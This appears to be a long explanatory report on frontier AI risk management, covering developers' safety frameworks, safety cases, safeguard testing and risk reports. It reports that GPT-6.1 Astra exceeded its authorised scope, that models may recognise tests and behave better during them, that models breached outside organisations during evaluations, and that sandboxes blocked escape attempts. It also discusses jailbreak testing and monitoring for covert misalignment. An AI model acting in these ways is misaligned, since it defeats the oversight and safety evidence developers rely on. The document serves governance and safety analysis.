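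The NIST framework and the ISO standard help a company organise this work, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means an auditor found the required management processes in place, but a company with good processes can still build an unsafe model.

### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

The largest developers had written their own frameworks before the Code. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the central rule of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If a model reaches a risk threshold, usually measured by its capabilities, the controls must reach a corresponding threshold of effectiveness.

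OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level can be released only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs these safeguards during development, which is why a finding about Astra affected OpenAI's researchers before any customer used the model.

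OpenAI counts an event as severe harm if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company doesn't make clear what probability of such an event it would accept. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase.

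In summer 2026, the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary finding on Astra led OpenAI to begin rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes controls the company had already introduced and says the framework will change to bring them together. By then, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

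A new OpenAI rule is much more specific than "sufficiently minimize". It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In the September incident, the written rule did not ensure a quick response, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop a training run.

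It also matters who applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Financial Times claim that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to numbered safety levels, each with standards for security and deployment. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, a model at the third level had to be highly unlikely to consistently give people with realistic access and resources information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also committed to pause training more capable models if it could not meet the required standard.

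Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change publicly and at length. But if Anthropic misses a standard, outsiders can no longer infer from that alone that it will pause.

Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, many of which have a recommended level of security against theft of the weights. Version 3.0, from 2025, made several levels less precise. For AI research, version 2.0 described a model that substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The old figure gave assessors something to measure against, though it may have been poorly chosen. Google DeepMind calls its levels for misalignment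 exploratory and attaches no acceptance criteria to them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision not to proceed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

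The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. A capability threshold alone would not explain this decision, because OpenAI had already rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and released that model with restrictions. OpenAI relies increasingly on alignment once customers use a model, so a model that exceeds its permissions weakens one of the main controls that would justify releasing it.

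The case shows that a developer's assessment can stop a planned release, but it is less useful as a guide to future decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework describes how a well-aligned model should behave but sets no measurable limit, so outsiders can't compare the assessment's result with a published threshold.

### Whether the assessment selects the controls

A risk assessment determines which controls are used, includes their measured effect, and must be redone if the controls change.

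OpenAI's treatment of its cyber models supports the claim that developers choose controls based on risk assessments. In August it imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra because of a preliminary finding, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI also rated this model Critical and at first offered it only to selected customers approved for advanced security work. On the same day, it made the model's predecessor, rated High, available to all customers approved for that work.

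However, an assessment usually determines how strong the protection must be, rather than which control provides it. In the hospital example, a different framework could accept a much stronger classifier instead of vetting. Cost, speed and the needs of legitimate users would also affect the choice.

Some controls don't depend on this assessment. A chatbot provider has to tell people that they are talking to a machine even if it finds no systemic risk. Developers also train almost every model to refuse some requests long before they assess the finished version. The assessment therefore mainly determines which additional controls a more dangerous model needs.

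### Whether the controls' measured effect enters the assessment

The Code explicitly requires providers to assess whether their controls work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Providers then use the results to help decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers' frameworks are much weaker on this point. Stelling and colleagues scored them on whether they set measurable thresholds for controls against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and gave no developer more than 10%. No developer scored above 25% for showing that its misuse controls met its own thresholds.

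Developers measure their controls, as Anthropic did when it counted successful attacks on its classifiers. But a measurement can't settle the decision unless the developer has set a limit beforehand. Without one, a developer that finds one serious vulnerability in 200,000 attempts could call the result excellent or unacceptable, and either conclusion would be consistent with its framework.

### Whether changed controls require a new assessment

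The claim holds almost without exception before release. If a provider adds a control because it found the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable, rather than assume that the control solved the problem. The provider needn't repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

After release, the provider must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Switching off an output filter that the justification depends on would require an update, but correcting a spelling mistake in a refusal message would not. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

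The Code's glossary treats versions with different safety mitigations as different versions of the model, so changing a filter creates a new version even if the weights stay the same. A stricter filter can also need a new test, since it may block people whose work reduces the risk.

### When the controls come first

A provider can reasonably start with its standard set of controls for a new model. Refusal training and basic monitoring are sensible precautions for any capable model, and OpenAI would have taken a greater risk by waiting for a final rating before it restricted Astra.

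The danger is that the provider then writes an assessment that its controls will pass. If it has a good chat filter, it may write only scenarios in which a criminal asks for instructions in a chat. Every test could succeed, and the results could be accurate for the filter, but the assessment would still mislead readers about the model because nobody had examined what it does as an agent with network access.

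A provider can also change the acceptance criterion. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which according to Stelling and colleagues exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4 or for other reasons, such as technical ones.

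Several requirements in the Code make it harder to do this unnoticed. Providers must record and explain each change to their framework, and state in the Model Report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office sees more than the favourable examples.

The deadline for the framework is less helpful because a provider can finalise the framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the test results. A better safeguard would be to record the scenarios and acceptance criteria before testing begins and have someone outside the product team keep the dated copy. An assessor could then compare that copy with the final report.

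### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared what twelve developers promise in their frameworks, scoring each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" act.

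| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
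| Best existing practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The other seven companies scored between 8% and 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably by making promises that at least one competitor has already made. Governance has the most room for this kind of improvement, probably because banks and other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Even the best existing practices in risk analysis score only 39%, which suggests that developers still lack good methods for it.

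Some of the lowest scores were for the early steps of an assessment. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that hasn't defined an acceptable level of risk can't show that its controls reduce risk enough.

The scores measure documents, so a company with careful internal procedures and a short framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share its evaluation results. A company also gets credit in the study for having a threshold, even one that is far too high.

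Scoring involves judgement, although the researchers publish their reasons for all 780 individual scores. The ranking also depends on the weights. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third overall but would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind if the governance group were excluded. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The Anthropic score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, so it is weak evidence about version 3.

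### Developers that set their own acceptance criteria

One objection to this arrangement is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code lets each provider define its own tiers, and a provider could set them so high that its model never reaches a tier that would delay the release. Several frameworks make the problem worse by judging risk relative to what competitors do. If one company lowers its standards, the others can argue that doing the same adds little risk.

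The usual reply is that nobody else can yet set better criteria, because developers know most about their models and a limit written into law might be wrong or quickly go out of date. The Code also requires developers to explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable, to give the AI Office the unredacted framework and normally to involve independent evaluators. California can hold a large developer to its published framework.

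This reply is persuasive about who should draft the criteria, but less so about who should approve them. An independent evaluator can find that a model breaks into 44% of simulated networks without having any power to decide that the limit should have been 40%. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce now work inside the company. They may likewise discover that a control works badly without having any power to decide how well it has to work.

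The AI Office could fill this gap by rejecting a provider's criteria as too lenient. To do so consistently, it would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable. It could begin by comparing the frameworks it receives and asking any provider with an unusually high limit to justify the difference. That would identify the most lenient providers, but it would not help if every provider had set its limit too high.

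## Showing that the controls reduce risk enough

Once a provider has set a limit on acceptable risk, it still has to show that its model stays below the limit. Test results don't show this by themselves. Anthropic's paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its newest classifier design, but that figure says nothing about how many people will try to misuse the model or how much harm they could do. To get from a test result to a decision, the provider needs an argument with four premises:

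1. The provider has described the threat correctly.
2. The tests resemble real attempts to cause that harm.
3. The controls work as well in use as they did in the tests.
4. The harm that remains is below the acceptance criterion.

A safety case is this argument written down, with evidence for each part. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

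The conclusion depends on all four premises, so excellent test results can't make up for a badly described threat. If an assessor is 90% confident in each premise, and the doubts about each are independent, the assessor should be only about 66% confident that all four are true.

### Where the argument can fail

A provider may prepare for the wrong attack. Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use in a stated environment. Someone who wants to misuse a model won't keep to either. A provider can partly address this by testing whether the model helps with the easiest harmful tasks, or those closest to harmless work. If testers can't get help with these, they probably can't get help with harder ones. This argument is most convincing when there are few ways to cause the harm, so it is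 stronger for one well-understood kind of weapon than for cyberattacks in general.

The tests may also be too easy for the controls to pass. A provider might hire 50 testers for a month, while millions of people can use the released model for a year. The provider can compensate by hiring testers who are more skilled than the attackers it worries about, giving them at least as much money and information as those attackers have, and paying them well for success. Such a test may overstate what a novice could do, which is safer than understating it, but it would not support a claim that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service.

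Even a realistic test shows only how well the controls worked on the day of the test. Somebody may later publish a new jailbreak, or an employee may change a setting, as happened during an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The provider therefore has to keep testing after release. It also needs evidence that it can fix a broken control before anyone can use the gap to cause serious harm.

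The numbers in the final comparison with the limit are usually the hardest to defend. For example, nobody knows how many people will try to make a weapon next year. A provider can use deliberately high estimates and check which of them would change the decision if they were wrong. The exact number of attempts matters little if the risk stays below the limit even with five times as many, but the provider should not treat the result as a pass if 20% more attempts would push the risk over the limit.

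### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on its own tests of developers' safeguards. The example continues the invented case of the provider whose model could help criminals break into a hospital's network.

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
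|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | Turns a policy into a claim about the safeguards, naming the attackers and any assumptions | "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent people with ordinary computer skills from using the model to break into a hospital" |
| Plan the safeguards | Lists safeguards that block harmful behaviour, restrict access, and keep the other safeguards effective | Refusal training and a classifier; identity checks; a process for fixing new jailbreaks |
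| Document the evidence | Tests the safeguards, separately or together, and has outsiders collect or check evidence | Paid testers attack the whole system, and an outside organisation reviews the results |
| Plan regular reassessment | Decides how and when to test again | New tests every three months, and whenever a serious jailbreak becomes public |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Writes a justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism and, if possible, publishes a redacted version | The provider explains why it expects the safeguards to meet the requirement until the next test |

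The written requirement shows which evidence is relevant. Testing the classifier on a collection of old jailbreaks is easy to repeat and useful for spotting a sudden decline in performance, but the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier will stop criminals who adapt to it. To assess that, the developer needs people or software to look for new weaknesses.

The principles do not cover theft of the model's weights, so a developer needs a separate argument about that risk. The final step also leaves the developer to decide how much evidence is enough, which requires an estimate of the remaining harm.

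### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose experts expect 100 serious attempts a year to cause a particular kind of disaster, and access to the model without controls would make each attempt 2 percentage points likelier to succeed. All the figures in this example are invented. Without controls, the model would add this many disasters a year:

100 × 0.02 = 2

The provider has two layers of control, refusal training and an output classifier. In tests, each fails to stop 10% of the attempts. The provider will accept at most 0.05 extra disasters a year, or one every 20 years. Whether it meets this limit depends on how often the two layers fail together.

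| Controls | Share of attempts that get past them | Extra disasters a year | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | No |
| Two layers that fail independently | 10% × 10% = 1% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Two layers, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 10% × 50% = 5% | 0.1 | No |

Testing the two layers separately would give the same results in both of the lower rows, because the classifier could miss 10% of all attempts in either case. The rows differ in which attempts it misses. A request disguised as ordinary laboratory work might get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples.

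The provider should test the second layer on attempts that have already got past the first, as with two detectors that share false alarms. In this example, the second layer can miss at most 25% of those attempts, since 2 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.05. If it misses 2 out of 20, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. If it misses 10 out of 100, the upper limit is about 16%, which is low enough. Because the first layer stops 90% of attempts, the provider would need about 1,000 attempts to get 100 that reach the second layer.

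The calculation also assumes that an attacker tries only once, but attackers can reword a request and try again. If 1% of rewordings get past both layers, and each try is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A provider that puts the failure rate for single requests into the table would greatly underestimate the risk. However, 100 tries take time, and a harmful project may need answers to many different requests. The provider can estimate how much this delay reduces the risk.

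### From testers' effort to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, measure safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. Their example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

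The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Testers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each tester, it plots the number of requests answered against the time spent bypassing the safeguards.

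Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, the software notifies testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. If a new account takes four days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 20 days. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use, such as buying a stolen identity.

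To turn time into risk, the developer uses this formula:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Experts estimate all four for a world without the assistant. They then use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate p(t) for people using the unprotected assistant.

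The time that testers needed enters through a second formula:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Someone with the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. With the safeguards on, the same person needs an extra E(r) days to get the same answers. The person reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift. (Their printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

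In another invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt, and each successful attempt counts as one disaster. Testers find that 30 days of work with the protected assistant achieve as much as 10 days without safeguards, and 90 days achieve as much as 30. But 180 days achieve as much as 100, because testers can reuse a method once they find one that works.

| Time the person will spend | People a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
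|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 4% | 9% | 4.4% |
| Expected disasters a year | | 0.70 | 2.70 | 0.74 |

The safeguards reduce the number of disasters the assistant adds from 2 a year to 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.05. They work because most people who attempt the task give up before the assistant has helped them enough to matter, although the task remains possible.

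All the remaining risk comes from the ten most persistent people. If there were 15 of them, and 25 people in the middle group, the assistant would add 0.06 disasters a year and fail. The decision therefore depends on an expert's guess about how many people would keep trying for six months, and testing the classifier could not improve that guess. An assessor who saw only the final figure of 0.04 would not know this.

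The method counts delay more fully than deterrence. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, which makes the estimate more cautious because it leaves out the risk reduction from people who never start because they expect a ban or a visit from the police. It also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards are on. This may make the estimate less cautious, since a sensible attacker would concentrate on the requests that the safeguards handle badly.

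### Keeping the risk low after release

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps testing the safeguards while people use the assistant, and corrects any dangerous weakness within a month. If there is no quick technical fix, the developer may have to restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a sudden failure in which one jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because people who began a new attempt still needed time to finish it. This leaves two months to spare, but the result depends on illustrative figures and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to make an attempt, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes public. If the harm takes only a few days, as some cyberattacks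 might, a month is far too slow. The researchers leave such fast threats as an open problem.

The developer then arranges its evidence under three main claims. The first is that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices in one particular way. The second is that the risk from this kind of help stays below the limit while the safeguards and policies are in place. The third is that the developer will keep them in place.

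Breaking the argument down like this lets a critic reject one claim without disputing the rest. It also shows how often the evidence is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the developer has found every important route to harm, whether the harmful requests are representative, and whether the estimates are cautious enough. To support the claim that safeguards will stay in place, the developer cites its own policies and the belief that outsiders are unlikely to remove them, but this doesn't address the possibility that its own staff could remove them by accident.

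Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more useful than no model. Their view is reasonable when the developer uses the model to find the assumptions that matter most. It would be less reasonable for a company to publish 0.04 as if it had measured the number. Making every estimate extremely cautious isn't a solution either, because the developer might restrict a useful product over a risk that barely exists.

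### When testers find nothing

A control that nobody has broken may be strong, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Suppose a control has a serious weakness that a skilled tester would find after 200 hours on average, with an equal chance of finding it in each hour. A tester who works for 20 hours has about a 90% chance of missing it. After 600 hours, the chance of missing it falls to 5%.

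An assessor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the weakness existed should lower that estimate to about 48% after 20 hours of unsuccessful testing, and to about 5% after 600. The 20-hour test provides almost no information, but reporting only that "external experts could not break the safeguards" would make it indistinguishable from the 600-hour test.

Even 600 hours of testing is convincing only if the testers used methods that could have found the weakness. Ten people who try the same familiar approach may learn little more than one would. A report on a failed attack should therefore include the hours spent, the testers' skills and access, what counted as success, and the reward offered for it. A successful attack is stronger evidence because it proves that a weakness exists, but the developer still has to estimate how many real attackers could find and use it.

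Software can try far more attacks than people can. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it set a goal of developing red-teaming, probably with a lot of automation, that surpasses the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. This is a demanding target for automated testing rather than a measured result.

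A fair comparison of software and human testers would give both the same model, safeguards and definition of success. It should count distinct serious weaknesses instead of successful prompts, since software can produce thousands of versions of one attack. Suppose the software finds 30 weaknesses and people find 20, including 8 that the software missed. A company that used only the software would miss those 8. Anthropic should also compare how serious the weaknesses are, because one that lets users get every harmful answer matters more than several that each reveal a single detail.

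### What outside testers need to see

A tester who receives only a refusal doesn't know which control stopped the request or how close it came to succeeding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. The company was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It found that testers who worked with a system repeatedly could find more complex weaknesses than those who evaluated it once.

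This access gives testers an advantage that most criminals don't have. It is the right choice for finding weaknesses quickly, but a developer can't simply use these testers' time as the novice's time in Clymer and colleagues' formula. The developer could have well-informed testers look for weaknesses first, then measure how long people with ordinary accounts take to find or use them.

Outside tests are worth having because they can find problems that remain after a developer has made major improvements. OpenAI restarted training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026, after adding safeguards. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. To judge the remaining risk, an assessor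 would also need to know how long the testers took, what access they had, and whether OpenAI has fixed the vulnerabilities.

Some claims depend on records instead of new tests. After Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during evaluations, the company told Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour in all three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar replied in a letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs. With the logs, an independent team could run the same actions through those safeguards and see which actions were stopped. Anthropic might have to remove customers' data or security details first, but an assessor could examine the records without publishing them.

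The agreement between the developer and the tester also affects the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 before release, with ten business days of access through the interface that customers use. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR said it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research, so the review is not evidence that the model's safeguards against misuse were adequate.

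*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that under a new arrangement with OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. These claims are specific enough for the team to reject one and accept the others.

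OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs independent evidence or a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish something an employee said. If OpenAI refuses to provide a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms should help readers tell an unsupported conclusion from one whose support is confidential, though they don't guarantee that readers will see the evidence.

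### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic now publishes regular reports that consider its models' capabilities and its controls together. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the August edition covers February to July 2026 and assesses four threats. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It kept automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

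For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, which together answer four questions.

| Question | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Could a model cause serious harm without anyone noticing? | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) |
| Would a model try? | Expected harm from known misalignment is low (2); severe, unknown misalignment across all situations is very unlikely (3); expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment in particular situations is low (4); risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately created is low (8) |
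| Would the controls prevent a catastrophe? | Likely, for known misalignment or misalignment limited to some situations (5); somewhat likely, for unknown misalignment across all situations (6) |
| Has Anthropic considered the right threats? | The threat modelling is sufficient (7) |

The argument relies more on the controls if a model misbehaves only in some situations, because Anthropic can observe the model in others and is more confident that its controls would work. If a model were misaligned in every situation and nobody knew, Anthropic rates its controls as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In that case, the argument relies mostly on claim 3, that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

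Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each kind alone supports only a conclusion such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with layers of control, the four together can support "very unlikely" only if they don't all have the same weakness.

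A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether the kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the model is misaligned, and each of the four kinds of evidence is half as likely to look this good if the model is misaligned as if it is not. If the four are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 1.5%. If they all depend on the same assumption, and so count as only one, it falls to about 11%. One possible shared weakness is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

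Outside reviewers have examined parts of the argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish that Anthropic's monitoring works as described, because the reviewers did not test the monitoring.

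METR had much more access when it examined automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high. The disagreement about the threshold matters because a company that recognises the warning too late also starts preparing stronger controls too late.

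Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. For the rest, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

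Who chooses the reviewers also matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select the company's board, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewer. This makes it harder for managers to pick only sympathetic reviewers.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI acknowledged that these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities can appear as models improve.

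It is difficult to make a safety case for training because training changes the model. The developer can test the current version, but the safety case must also cover versions that don't exist yet. The developer therefore has to rely more on containment and on evidence from earlier training runs. It also has to repeat the tests as training continues, because a safety case approved before the run starts could be out of date long before it ends.

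OpenAI's guidelines cover much of the evidence that such an argument would need:

- **Alignment.** Developers should check training data and graders for anything that rewards cheating. They should also track how often models recognise tests, with a level at which the run has to stop. The Indian Express adds that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
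- **Containment.** Developers should have versions of the model from the training run attack the sandbox, as well as every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** Developers should look for harmful actions while the run is in progress, and keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, to review each safety case, and for any one of them to be able to stop the run. Performance reviews for managers responsible for the run should be based partly on the quality of the safety case and of any incident response. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model.

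Separate vetoes are useful if the managers have different information or different reasons to object. If all three read the same summary, they may miss the same mistake, just as two similar classifiers might. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by asking for dissenting views, including an exercise in which people imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. An outside assessor with access to the original test results would provide a more independent check.

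In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count it as an incident when a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a control stops it. This would improve the evidence, because if a sandbox blocks 50 escape attempts and the developer records only successful escapes, its records will show no incidents, even though the model's alignment has failed 50 times and only the sandbox is preventing harm.

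A developer could follow every guideline and still not have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidelines cover which controls to use and whom to hold responsible, but in the safety case the developer also has to explain how likely an escape still is and why that is low enough.

On 1 December, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported a broader OpenAI proposal that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. If each developer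 measured its own models and approved its own safety case, a common threshold would do little to make their decisions comparable.

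## When an assessment stops being valid

A risk assessment covers one version of a model, with one set of controls and one range of uses. If any of these changes, the conclusion may no longer hold, even if the original tests were sound.

### What can change after an assessment

With its controls in place, the bank's chatbot from the first section got 0.15% of fee questions wrong, or about 15 a month. The bank had decided to accept at most 20 a month. Several kinds of change could undermine that decision.

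| Change | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone adds "always give a definite answer" | The chatbot still has the instructions that the bank tested |
| Classifier setting | An engineer loosens the filter on fees | The control works as well in use as it did in the test |
| New tools | The bank lets the chatbot move money between accounts | The worst the chatbot can do is give a wrong answer |
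| More computing at inference | The AI company lets the model work longer on each request | The tests brought out the most the model can do |
| Fine-tuning | The bank trains the model on sales transcripts | The weights in use are the ones the bank tested |
| New users | The bank opens the chatbot to five times as many customers | The bank's estimate of how people use the chatbot is right |

New users can invalidate an assessment even if the chatbot stays the same. If customers ask 50,000 questions a month instead of 10,000, the same error rate produces about 75 wrong answers, far above the limit. Repeating the accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the error rate has not changed.

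Extra computing power matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked. A provider that allowed only one attempt per task in its assessment would have reported the 5% success rate.

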